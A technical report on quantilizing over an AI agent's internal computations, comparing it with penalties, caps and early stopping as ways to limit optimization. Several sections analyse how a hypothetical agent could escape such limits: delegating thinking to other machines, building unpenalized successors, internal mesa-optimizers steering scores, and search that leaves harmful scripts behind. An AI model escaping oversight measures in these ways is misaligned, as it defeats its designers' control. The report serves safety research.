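# Quantilizing over which computations an AI agent runs

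## Background: quantilizers and decisions about what to compute

Quantilization is a rule for choosing among options when the only available measure of their value is imperfect. A quantilizer ranks the options by that measure, keeps a fixed top fraction, and picks from that fraction at random, whereas a maximizer picks the top-ranked option. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the rule in 2015 to limit how hard an artificial agent optimizes.

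Taylor's proposal concerns outward actions, such as placing a trade or sending a message. An agent also chooses internal steps that nobody outside it sees. Before acting, it can run a search, simulate a plan or take another step of reasoning, and what it runs affects what it then does. A *computation* is one such unit of internal work, and *deliberation* is the whole sequence of computations that an agent runs before acting. This report is about what happens when the quantilizer's options are computations.

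Quantilizing over which computations an agent runs has no standard published treatment. Anyone who wants one has to combine two separate literatures: the work on quantilizers that followed Taylor, and the theory of metareasoning, dating from the 1960s, about how an agent should decide what to think about.

### Why maximizing an imperfect score is risky

Designers can rarely specify everything they care about, so an agent ranks its options by a *score*, an estimate of value that leaves things out. The omissions may hardly matter among ordinary options, but they matter at the top of the ranking, because an option can get there either by being very good or by being badly misjudged. Searching harder for high scores turns up more of the misjudged options. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

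*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model's three possible outputs have true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, on which the same outputs score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output gets the highest reward. If that output is rare in ordinary use, reward and acceptability still correlate positively, and a check on typical samples would suggest that the reward tracks quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in training large models, where strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were scarce in the data behind its evaluator.

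Most known cases of this are harmless. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when such cases would become harmful, and they compare two ignorant agents. One follows a policy that reflects no knowledge of the world or of the designer's wishes, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other knows the world thoroughly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants, and it may rearrange everything in reach. Marklund et al. prove that, under their conditions, a capable enough maximizer of almost any fixed objective about outcomes falls below a safety threshold between the performance of these two agents, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions. The result assumes a wide gap between the two ignorant agents,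 so it is only as convincing as that assumption. The remedy they derive is to constrain the agent's capabilities by the right amount.

A quantilizer constrains the selection instead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates why this could work with a big heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is almost certainly fine, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible may choose only among bad apples.

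### The quantilizer

The definition uses a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a *base distribution* D over actions that the designer broadly trusts, such as the frequencies with which a person would take each action. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact construction. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their total probability under D reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The quantilizer then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and gives every lower-scoring action probability zero. With q = 1 it draws from D, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches always choosing the best-scoring action that has nonzero probability under D.

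*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's article on quantilizers, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, let the score be profit, and suppose D gives probability 0.5 to a dull trade that earns 2, 0.4 to a decent trade that earns 6, 0.099 to a shrewd trade that earns 12, and 0.001 to a manoeuvre that earns 100 and sets off a crash. The crash does harm worth 500, which the score doesn't count.

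With q = 0.1, the eligible tenth of D consists of the manoeuvre and the shrewd trade, and the quantilizer picks them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99. With q = 0.01, only part of the shrewd trade's probability under D is eligible. The manoeuvre takes up 0.001 of the available 0.01 and the shrewd trade takes up the remaining 0.009, so the quantilizer picks them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

| Rule | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
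| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw from D (q = 1) | 4.69 | 0.5 | 4.19 |
| q = 0.5 | 7.38 | 1 | 6.38 |
| q = 0.1 | 12.88 | 5 | 7.88 |
| q = 0.01 | 20.80 | 50 | −29.20 |
| Take the best-scoring trade | 100 | 500 | −400 |

Harder optimization pays for a while and then ruins the trader. Nobody could read the turning point off the scores, which only go up.

### The cost bound and its converse

Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution and h(a) for the *hidden cost* of action a, meaning harm, never negative, that the score leaves out. No action's probability under Q exceeds its probability under D divided by q. That holds by construction for the actions above the cut-off, and the straddling action gets less than its full share. The cost bound follows in one line:

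Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a).

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution. For a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit is ten times the expected hidden cost of D, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is a hundred times. The trades above reach this limit because all of their hidden cost is in the top-scoring option.

The proof does not require knowing h, so the designer does not have to guess which options are dangerous or why. The designer only has to believe that D is tolerably safe on average. However, the guarantee is relative to D, so if a random draw from D already carries a serious expected harm, a bound of ten times that harm is not reassuring. MIRI also lists two situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly, namely repeated games and base distributions whose ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. In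 the second situation, large harms and large benefits may cancel out under D, and a quantilizer can keep the harms while losing the benefits that offset them.

Taylor also proved a converse. Suppose a rule P keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution D, for every possible non-negative cost function. For any action a, one such function assigns a cost of 1/D(a) to a and zero to every other action. Its expected value is 1 under D and P(a)/D(a) under P, so P(a) can be at most D(a)/q. This cap applies to every action. The rule with the highest expected score under these caps gives the best-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. This rule is the q-quantilizer. A designer who insists on protection against all hidden costs therefore cannot get a better score with any other rule, though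 one who knows something about the costs perhaps can.

Carey shows that the method with the best worst-case guarantee depends on how the score can err. Quantilizing is best when the score may overrate actions badly but can underrate them only by a limited amount. If the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only a little, plain maximizing or plain imitation of D is best. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

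Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards: a car that earned reward for moving right, a hopping robot that earned it for leaning forward, and a pinball game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The reward maximizers exploited the wrong reward in all three, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation of human play only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theorem applies. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, which fits these results.

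### Computations as choices

A chess program that has examined a few lines of play must decide whether to look further before it moves and, if so, where. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the idea of using decision theory to make this choice to two 1968 papers, one by Matheson and one by I. J. Good. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that solve this problem optimally before they act. Decisions about which computation to run are called *meta-level* decisions, to distinguish them from *object-level* decisions about which outward action to take.

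Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game programs on this idea in the late 1980s. Their central quantity is the *value of computation*: the expected improvement in the eventual decision from running a computation, minus the price of running it. A computation can improve a decision only by changing it. Say the current best move has an estimated value of α, and a computation might revise the estimate for some other move to x. If x comes out above α, the program switches and gains x − α; otherwise it gains nothing. The average over possible results is the expected benefit:

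E(benefit) = ∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, over all x above α,

where p(x) is the probability density of the revised estimate. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a conference paper of 1990 that went online much later, uses this formula inside a two-step loop. Keep running the computation with the highest expected net value until none has positive value, then make the move that looks best. In a small match at the board game Othello, the program beat a standard search of depth six by six games to two, and it examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million.

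Later work describes deliberation as a Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice, with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues) illustrates this *metalevel* process with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Each state is a *belief state*, which here consists of a probability distribution for each city over its chance of serious damage. The actions are the available computations, in this case slow simulations of one city each, plus a stop action. Running a simulation incurs a penalty and moves the manager to a new belief state, with probabilities that depend on the current one. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best evacuation plan under the current beliefs. The value of a computation x is the expected improvement over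 stopping now from running x and continuing optimally, minus the penalties for all the simulations run along the way. Stopping therefore has value zero, and the ideal agent keeps running the computation with the highest value until none has positive value.

In probability theory, an agent already has every conclusion that a computation could produce, so how it can learn anything by computing is an old puzzle. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (Klimenko, Kurniawati and Gallagher, 2018) avoids this puzzle by giving the search algorithm access to only some features of each position, so that expanding a branch of the search tree reveals something new in the ordinary statistical sense.

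### Whether to simulate once more

One case from a model in Hay and colleagues is small enough to work out by hand. An agent must choose between a familiar option, which succeeds half the time, and an unfamiliar one, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so both options start with an expected value of 1/2. The agent may simulate the unfamiliar option before choosing.

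One simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. If it succeeds, standard updating raises the estimate for the unfamiliar option to 2/3, and the agent takes that option. If it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the agent takes the familiar option, still worth 1/2. The expected value after one simulation is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12, which is 1/12 more than before. Considered on its own, the simulation is worth running if doing so reduces the agent's utility by less than 1/12, about 0.083.

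Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second success would raise the estimate from 2/3 to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, level with the familiar option. Neither result would give the agent a reason to change its choice, so the second simulation on its own has no benefit and its net value is negative. But the agent could plan to run a second simulation and then run a third only if the second fails, which has probability 1/3. After that failure the two options are tied, and a third simulation has an expected benefit of 1/20. The whole plan has an expected benefit of 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/60 and runs 4/3 simulations on average, so it is worth following if each simulation costs less than 1/80.

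If each simulation subtracts c = 0.01 from the agent's payoff, an agent that values each computation as if it were the last will stop after one success, while the ideal agent will continue. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this *myopic* rule continues computing, the optimal policy does too, so the rule can err only by stopping too soon, which it often does. They also show that in this model the optimal policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c = 0.01.

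In realistic problems nobody can calculate the exact value of a computation, because that would mean solving for every later computation as well. Practical systems use estimates, which vary in quality. In tests by Callaway and colleagues on choices like the one above, with two to five uncertain options, the optimal policy earned 0.660 on average, a learned approximation earned 0.654, and the myopic rule earned 0.60. Always thinking for as long as allowed earned 0.20.

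Current AI systems use even rougher estimates. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that can refine each imagined step of a plan up to four times, continuing while the predicted gain exceeds a threshold. In the theory, this gain is an increase in task utility, but the planner uses the reduction in its own prediction error instead. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta, built out of language models, that repeats four stages: it assesses what the work so far has established, proposes possible next computations, evaluates which is worth the resources it would use, and dispatches the chosen work. A prompted model makes the evaluation as a qualitative judgment, which the paper distinguishes from a calculated or learned value of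 computation. With GPT-5.5, the agent passed 71.5% of tests on a program-reconstruction benchmark, against 63.7% for a version with the same workers and simpler control.

### Replacing the maximum by a random draw

All of these systems rank computations by an imperfect estimate and favor whatever ranks highest. Taylor devised the quantilizer for the same problem in choosing actions, and applying it to computations requires only a small change to the standard loop. A quantilizing agent draws a computation at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution γ over computations, ranked by estimated net value, whereas Russell's program always runs the one with the highest estimate.

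```
inputs:
    γ      base distribution over computations, including "stop"
    score  estimated value of a computation, given current beliefs
    q      fraction of γ that stays eligible (0 < q ≤ 1)

b ← initial belief state
repeat:
    draw N computations from γ
    sort them by score in belief state b, best first
    pick x at random from the first qN of them (rounded up)
    if x is "stop", leave the loop
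    run x and update b
choose an outward action using b
```

The score is the agent's estimate, however rough, of the value of computation. The number q sets how much weight the agent gives that estimate. Safety depends on the distribution γ, which might record how often a careful human analyst would take each kind of reasoning step. Finding a trustworthy γ is a hard problem of its own.

Suppose an agent is working on a proof whose central lemma is still unverified. Let γ give probability 0.5 to trying to prove the lemma, 0.3 to having the existing argument checked, 0.15 to starting over and 0.05 to stopping. If the score ranks starting over first and checking second, a maximizer always starts over. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.3 starts over half the time and has the argument checked the other half.

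Although the pseudocode uses a finite sample from γ, the bound still holds, by an elementary argument that is new here. Among N draws, a computation x appears N × γ(x) times on average. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of becoming the final pick, so the probability of picking x is at most γ(x)/q, whatever N is. A small sample only lowers the expected score somewhat. The argument assumes that drawing and scoring are themselves harmless. Since scoring is also computation, this assumption leads to a regress of deciding how to decide.

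Once every remaining computation has negative net value, "stop" ranks first with a score of zero, and a maximizer halts immediately. An exact quantilizer is certain to halt only if γ(stop) is at least q. With γ(stop) = 0.05 and q = 0.1, it halts half the time and otherwise runs another computation despite its negative net value. A designer could add a rule that ends deliberation whenever no candidate has a positive score, but the probability of stopping could then exceed its cap of γ(stop)/q, and the cost bound would no longer cover the harm of acting too early.

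For a single pass through the loop, the proof of the cost bound holds with x in place of a, if it makes sense to assign hidden costs to computations. However, the loop repeats, and the factor 1/q applies to one draw, not to the whole deliberation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* contains the closest existing mathematics. It extends quantilization to entire policies in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. A metalevel process has that form if the number of computations is capped and each has finitely many possible results, but the paper does not consider applying this to an agent's own reasoning.

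The last line of the pseudocode does not specify how the agent chooses its outward action. The agent could take the action that looks best in belief state b, or it could quantilize again over actions, with a separate D and q.

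## Must the reasoning be mild, or is a mild final choice enough?

An agent that quantilizes over its final outward actions may not need to quantilize over computations too. A designer could let the agent think as hard as it can and apply caution only when it chooses an action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Abram Demski, who proposed recursive quantilizers in 2018, have both given reasons to distrust that design, but a short proof supports it.

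### The case for mild reasoning

Yudkowsky calls the property he wants *mild optimization*. If asked to paint one car pink, an AI with this property paints the car and stops, rather than working to make ever more certain that the car is pink. His LessWrong article *Mild optimization* describes a seemingly mild rule that also allows extreme solutions. Suppose a pink car is worth 1, no pink car is worth 0, and the agent may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A modest plan passes, but so does one that uses up everything in reach to push the probability of a pink car to 0.99999999.

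A rule about the finished plan doesn't constrain the many smaller choices the agent made to reach it, such as which subgoal to pursue or which hypothesis to examine. Yudkowsky argues that at many of these steps, it would be just as easy to take the highest-ranking solution as a random high-ranking one.

Optimization can also arise without anyone designing it. *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky published, gives natural selection as the classic example. Natural selection optimized DNA so hard that some DNA came to specify brains, which optimize for goals of their own. Yudkowsky wants the optimizing power of such daemons to count against the agent's mildness, even when creating them took the agent hardly any effort. That would require measuring optimization, and Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues concede in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*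 that it isn't clear how to do this.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses *mesa-optimizer* instead of "daemon" for a trained model that itself searches for whatever scores high on some internal objective. Under the paper's definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm, not its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search. If this is right, a designer can't establish that an agent's reasoning is mild by looking at its final action. Hubinger and colleagues also wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers and that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood, so the paper supports a worry about more capable systems and doesn't report an observed failure.

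Yudkowsky gives a stricter version of his position in a list of design principles for a limited AI. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* explains that he wrote the list for a work of fiction. The list, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, requires that no part of the system look for the best solution to any problem whose model it had to learn. He reasons that a hard search ends in an extreme solution. Pushing one quality to an extreme also pushes correlated qualities, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something. This is a plausibility argument, and it applies to a search for a lemma as much as to a search for a trade.

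Demski's reason concerns the inputs to quantilization, which are the base distribution and the score. If the agent has to learn these, it must search for good ones, and that search also needs a score. In *Recursive Quantilizers II* he expects that designers will be unable to supply, at any level, a single function they would be happy to see optimized. A search for a safe way to search can exploit errors in the measure of safety, just as a search for profitable trades can exploit errors in the measure of profit.

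*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* rejects the obvious remedy of a monitor that learns from human labels which hypotheses are benign and which are malign, because the monitor's own hypotheses also come from a learning process and, without some reason to think otherwise, are malign just as often. Demski concludes that people need to be able to judge a thought by its entire chain of origin. They should also be able to tell the system that a pattern of thinking is bad without first working out what harm it would do. A random draw at the end of deliberation doesn't let them do either of these things.

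### What a random final choice guarantees

A mild final choice could still be safe even if Yudkowsky and Demski are right about all of this. Suppose the designer fixes D, the base distribution over outward actions, before the agent starts, and nothing the agent computes can alter it. The agent then reasons without restraint, scores the actions, and quantilizes over D using those scores. Let z stand for everything this reasoning produces, including the final scores.

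The following proof is new here, although all it does is average the inequality behind Taylor's cost bound. Whatever z turns out to be, the final draw obeys

P(a | z) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a.

Different scores change which actions are eligible, but no scores can lift an action above this cap. Averaging over z gives

P(a) = Σ P(z) P(a | z) ≤ D(a)/q,

where the sum runs over all possible z. The cost bound follows from this cap as before.

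The result does not depend on the probabilities P(z), so it makes no difference whether a maximizer, a careful person or a hostile daemon directed the thinking. Suppose a daemon inside the stock trader is steering toward a crash and controls every score. At worst, it can rank the crash-causing manoeuvre first, but honest profit estimates had already ranked it first, so with q = 0.1 the expected hidden cost is still 5. Taylor and colleagues justify quantilizing by imagining an adversary who chooses the worst hidden costs that still keep the average action's cost low. The cost bound holds even if the same adversary also chooses the scores.

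The bound also holds when the agent knows how to cause the disaster. Suppose a vault has 1,000 possible combinations, sampling from D produces a single attempt with a uniformly random combination, and opening the vault would be a disaster. An agent that has worked out the combination and maximizes a score favoring an open vault will certainly open it. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same knowledge and score opens it with probability at most 1%. The earlier argument applies separately to each possible combination.

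Requiring only the final choice to be mild also has practical advantages. The designer needs just one trusted distribution, over outward actions, and people's actions are easier to record than their thoughts. Drawing the action takes a few lines of code, which a programmer can check without understanding the reasoning that came before.

However, the cap also applies to good actions. If D gives a brilliant trade a probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer makes that trade with probability at most one in 100,000, however good its analysis. The main problem with quantilizers, according to Taylor and colleagues, is that it is hard to find a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will also probably solve the task. Anyone who wants an agent to find options that people rarely think of will be tempted to let its reasoning supply them, but the proof does not cover options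 generated that way.

### Computations that supply the options

Suppose the trader's planner searches hard for profit and returns 100 trades, and the trader picks at random from the ten with the highest scores. The final choice resembles quantilizing with q = 0.1, but all 100 trades may be variants of the manoeuvre that sets off a crash. If they are, the trader causes a crash whichever one it picks, and the expected hidden cost is 500, the same as for a maximizer.

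The inequality still holds with the planner's distribution in place of D, but nobody has any reason to trust that distribution. *Recursive Quantilizers II* limits the quantilizer's risk to at most c/q, where the catastrophe rate c is the probability that a random draw from the base distribution is catastrophic. With c = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the limit is 1%. If the planner's search raises c to 0.1 or more, the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

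Demski identified this kind of fault in his own earlier model, which evaluated its initial distributions only by their later consequences. This left them "wide open to inner optimizers and other problematic reasoning steps." A distribution can come from a process nobody would approve of and still produce good results for as long as anyone checks.

Fixing D in advance only partly closes this gap. For any rich set of actions, D has to be learned from records of what people did, and learning means searching over a model's parameters. If the trained model is a mesa-optimizer, the probabilities it gives to actions could reflect its own objective. Freezing the model before deliberation starts stops the agent's later thinking from changing D, but it doesn't remove any fault that training introduced. The theorem still holds for such a D, but the designer may be wrong to believe that D is tolerably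 safe.

### Harm from a computation and an action together

The proof also assumes that harm depends on the action alone. For example, an office assistant might, under D, email its working notes to a client with probability 0.3, which is harmless if the notes are ordinary. But if an unrestrained search for weaknesses in the client's software has left a working computer worm in the notes, sending them releases the worm and causes harm of 1,000. The expected harm is then 300 even with q = 1, when the assistant doesn't optimize its final choice at all and simply copies what a person would do.

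If ordinary reasoning left a worm in the notes one time in a million, the expected harm of a wholly ordinary assistant would be 0.0003. The final draw does limit how much worse the assistant behaves than D would with the same notes, but nothing limits how dangerous the notes are. In symbols, with a hidden cost h(z, a) that depends on both, the bound becomes

Σ P(z) P(a | z) h(z, a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(z) D(a) h(z, a),

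where both sums run over z and a. This time P(z) stays in the result, and an unrestrained agent can make the dangerous values of z as likely as it likes. In the vault example the corresponding probabilities describe which combination the vault has, and thinking can't change that. The assistant's thinking created the danger.

A defender of the mild final choice can reply that "email the notes" is a bad description of the action. If each option is the full text of a message, then D gives the text of a worm almost no probability, and harm again depends only on the action. But I think no such description helps when the danger lies outside the message.

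Suppose the search instead leaves a script on the assistant's machine that will run at the next routine restart. Restarting is ordinary and harmless in itself. The designer could redefine the action as "restart with this script in place", but then both the available actions and D depend on what the agent computed.

### Harm from the computation itself

Some computations cause harm before the agent chooses an action. The fictional list forbids the system to model other minds in accurate detail, partly because the simulated minds might have conscious experiences ("There could be Children in there!"). Suppose an agent has to predict how a frightened crowd will react to an evacuation order, and the most accurate method is to simulate the crowd in such detail that the simulated people suffer. Even if the agent then draws an ordinary action from D, the suffering has already happened. Whether a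 simulation can suffer is an open question, but reasoning can cause harm before a mild final choice even if simulations can't suffer. For example, a search could take over a shared server and stall a hospital's software.

A designer could treat every computation with outside effects as an outward action and pass it through the final quantilizer. That is sensible for renting servers or querying a website. But a designer who extends the rule to simulations and long searches has accepted Yudkowsky's argument for those computations, because the agent is then quantilizing over them and needs a base distribution that covers them.

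### Agents whose steps are fixed and known

Yudkowsky worries that mildness won't last, but he makes an exception for an agent whose cognitive steps all run locally, on fixed and known algorithms that accept good-enough solutions and definitely don't maximize. The agent must also not build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator, either in its environment or as a conditional step in its policy. A hard search could not enter such an agent unnoticed.

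The fictional list has a different exemption, which permits a search for the best solution in a small formal space that the programmers knew when they compiled the program. A quantilizer needs something like this because it must sort its sampled options by score. Russell's Othello program maximizes when it picks computations, so it fails Yudkowsky's first condition. It comes close to meeting the second, because it only examines positions in a game with fixed rules. Meta's agent built from language models meets neither condition, because its steps run on trained networks whose inner algorithms nobody wrote, and it assigns new work as it runs.

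How widely the exception applies depends a good deal on what "known" means. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a broader class of designs, in which people build a powerful AI out of algorithms they understand and the AI doesn't extensively modify itself. Its example is something like deep learning on a very large computing cluster, with people continuously monitoring it. But people can understand a training algorithm completely without knowing what algorithm the trained network runs, and the network might contain a mesa-optimizer. An agent could therefore belong to Arbital's class and still not qualify for the exception for mildness.

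Intending to build such an agent isn't enough either. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently from the way brains do it. An agent that would prefer to think very differently from the way it does might likewise build something that thinks the way it prefers, and supervisors might miss some cases. One commenter on the page doubts that self-modification deserves special treatment, arguing that if designers can control this year's AI systems, having those systems help design next year's doesn't make the next control problem significantly harder. Another commenter asks how to classify an agent that keeps replacing its original features with better ones it has learned. It never modifies itself in the classic sense, but after a while its steps are no longer the ones its designers knew.

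A mild final choice does help with calculators, because building one is an outward action. If people seldom build powerful optimizers, D gives such actions little probability, and the cap keeps the agent from building them much more often than people do. LessWrong describes this as the important idea in quantilization, because a quantilizer, unlike an agent that accepts anything good enough, isn't indifferent between staying as it is and turning itself into a maximizer. The cap no longer protects against this if the agent can write and run programs as part of its thinking, because it can then build the same optimizer without drawing an action from D.

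### How much harm the final choice can control

For the trader with q = 0.1, the final draw limits the expected hidden cost of the action to 5. If the trader's computations add another 0.1 through harm that the proof doesn't cover, the designer still controls nearly all the expected harm, and making the reasoning mild as well would gain almost nothing. If the computations add 50 instead, raising q to 1 only reduces the total from 55 to 50.5, so the designer has to reduce the harm from the computations themselves.

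A trader that chooses among four fixed trades on an isolated machine is probably close to the first case. An agent that writes its own plans, keeps files and runs code while it thinks could easily be in the second. The two views differ mainly on how much of the possible harm comes from running computations, from what those computations leave behind for later actions, and from their influence on which actions the agent can draw.

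## The rival view: put a price or a cap on thinking

A designer who wants to restrain an agent's reasoning could penalize each step of thinking or stop it after a fixed amount, instead of randomizing it. Neither method needs a trusted base distribution over computations, and programmers already know how to build simple versions. In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Megan Kinniment (2022) gives the example of a neural network that sets its own computing time and is penalized during training for taking longer.

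### Paying for each plan

Kinniment imagines a slot machine that charges a fixed price u and prints a ticket with a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. Each ticket stands for a plan that an agent thinks up and evaluates, and u stands for the penalty on the computation used to produce and evaluate that plan.

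Suppose the best ticket so far is worth b. Another ticket beats it with probability 1 − b, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − b)/2. The expected gain from buying another ticket is therefore (1 − b)²/2. The player should stop once this is less than u, which happens when b exceeds 1 − √(2u).

At a price of 0.02, the threshold is 0.8 and the player buys five tickets on average. At 0.005, the threshold is 0.9 and the average is ten. If a ticket costs more than 0.5, even the first isn't worth buying. This is the value of computation again, with the designer setting the price. The player needs to look only one step ahead because a ticket carries no information about the next one, and the gain from buying another shrinks as b rises.

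With a threshold of 0.8, the player accepts the first ticket above 0.8, even though the next one might be better. Accepting the first option that is good enough is called *satisficing*. The player is still maximizing the payoff minus the cost of the tickets, because once they have a ticket above 0.8, finding a better one would cost more, on average, than it would add to the payoff.

Kinniment suggests that this could make the design stable. The agent is mild only because mildness maximizes its utility, so it has no reason to change its decision rule. A satisficer or quantilizer, by contrast, follows a special rule that it might abandon.

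### When a price amounts to quantilizing

In the ticket model, charging an agent for thinking has the same effect as quantilizing. At a price of u per draw, the accepted ticket is a random draw from those above the threshold, which make up a fraction √(2u) of all tickets. A quantilizer with q = √(2u) chooses from the same tickets with the same probabilities. A price of 0.02 therefore corresponds to q = 0.2 and a price of 0.005 to q = 0.1, and the cost bound holds with factors of 5 and 10 respectively. This equivalence is new to this report and relies on Kinniment's assumptions that draws are independent, that each costs the same, and that the agent has correct beliefs about both.

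If the scores aren't uniform, the q that a given price produces depends on the scores. Suppose the stock trader from earlier draws trades from D and pays for each draw. Once it has found the shrewd trade, which earns 12, the only possible improvement is the manoeuvre that earns 100 and sets off a crash. Another draw finds the manoeuvre with probability 0.001, so its expected gain is 0.001 × 88 = 0.088. At a price of 0.10, the trader stops at the shrewd trade and causes a crash with probability 1%, like a 0.1-quantilizer. At a price of 0.08, it keeps drawing until it finds the manoeuvre, so a crash is certain.

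The same thing happens if the price stays at 0.10 but the score rates the manoeuvre at 1,000 instead of 100. Another draw is then worth 0.988, and the trader keeps drawing until it finds the manoeuvre. A price on thinking therefore protects least against the options that the score overrates most. A 0.1-quantilizer would still pick the manoeuvre only 1% of the time, because it uses the ranking of the options and ignores how large their scores are.

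A fixed limit on the number of draws doesn't have this weakness. If the trader draws ten trades and takes the best, it can choose the manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is among the ten, and the probability of that is just under 1%. More generally, taking the best of n draws makes any action at most n times as likely as under D, so the expected hidden cost is at most n times that of D. A cap of n draws therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The bound assumes that the options are random draws from D, but a capable agent usually searches in a more directed way.

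### Escaping the price

Kinniment doesn't expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents mild, partly because a penalty on thinking is very hard to specify. An agent penalized for its own computation could send the work to another machine or build a successor that isn't penalized. Either move would be extremely good by the goal as written. The designer could try to penalize the agent for all the thinking it causes, but would then have to exclude the thinking that people do in the future.

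Even a flawed penalty may help keep the agent from escaping it. At the first step the agent hasn't delegated anything yet, so it faces the full penalty and takes the first plan that is good enough. If ordinary good plans greatly outnumber plans that escape the penalty, it will probably take an ordinary one.

However, this protection weakens over time. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the probability that the agent has escaped approaches 100%. With a 1% chance per step, it is 63% after 100 steps and 99% after 500. Keeping the total probability below 1% over 1,000 steps requires a chance of about one in 100,000 per step. After a full escape, the agent starts maximizing again at the next step, because only the price was preventing it.

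Partial escapes also make things worse, because they lower the effective price of searching, so the agent searches more and is more likely to find another escape. In the ticket model, cutting the price from 0.02 to 0.005 doubles the number of plans the agent examines. Kinniment warns that this feedback could produce sharp shifts from satisficing to maximizing after a change in the penalty's strength or in how rewarding the agent thinks its options are. The trader's jump from a 1% risk to a certain crash shows that a sharp shift is possible even without an escape.

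Delegation also limits the claim about stability. Even though the agent has no reason to change its decision rule, it has a good reason to delegate its thinking to something the penalty doesn't cover.

### Charging for time

LessWrong lists a 2019 proposal by Linda Linsefors to penalize time. The agent chooses a finishing time T along with its plan, and maximizes

U(T) − λT,

where U(T) is a bounded measure of how good the world is at time T, and λ is the price of a unit of time. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the agent never plans to continue past 100 hours, because even complete success wouldn't repay the delay.

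Linsefors prefers physical time to a count of operations because delegated work takes time as well. An agent therefore can't avoid the limit just by delegating, but it could still rent a thousand machines and do far more thinking in each hour. The agent also still looks for the best combination of plan and finishing time, so its search need not be mild. And it isn't clear what a powerful agent would do after T. If it is unsure whether T has passed, only the cases in which T hasn't passed affect its score, so it would keep acting for those cases however unlikely they became.

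### Stopping early

Early stopping means ending a machine learning training run before the model fits its training data too closely. Taylor and colleagues call it an example of ad hoc mild optimization. Game designers do something similar when they limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches, because that is easier than writing down the goal of challenging a player but not too much. In both cases the designer can find a good limit by trial and error, but that isn't an option when a mistake could be catastrophic.

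*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces trial and error with a proven stopping rule, which it tests in small simulated environments. Training on an imperfect reward stops when further changes in behavior add too little of that reward. The threshold depends on θ, the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the imperfect reward and the true one, treating both as vectors. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule usually gives up some reward, because it stops training as soon as continuing might lower the reward under any reward function within θ of the imperfect one.

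The designer also has to know θ. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and compare the imperfect objective with it. The paper concludes that developers need to limit optimization anyway, perhaps by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. That seems a reasonable precaution, but developers who don't know where the breaking point is will find it hard to choose a limit and can't tell whether it leaves a wide enough safety margin.

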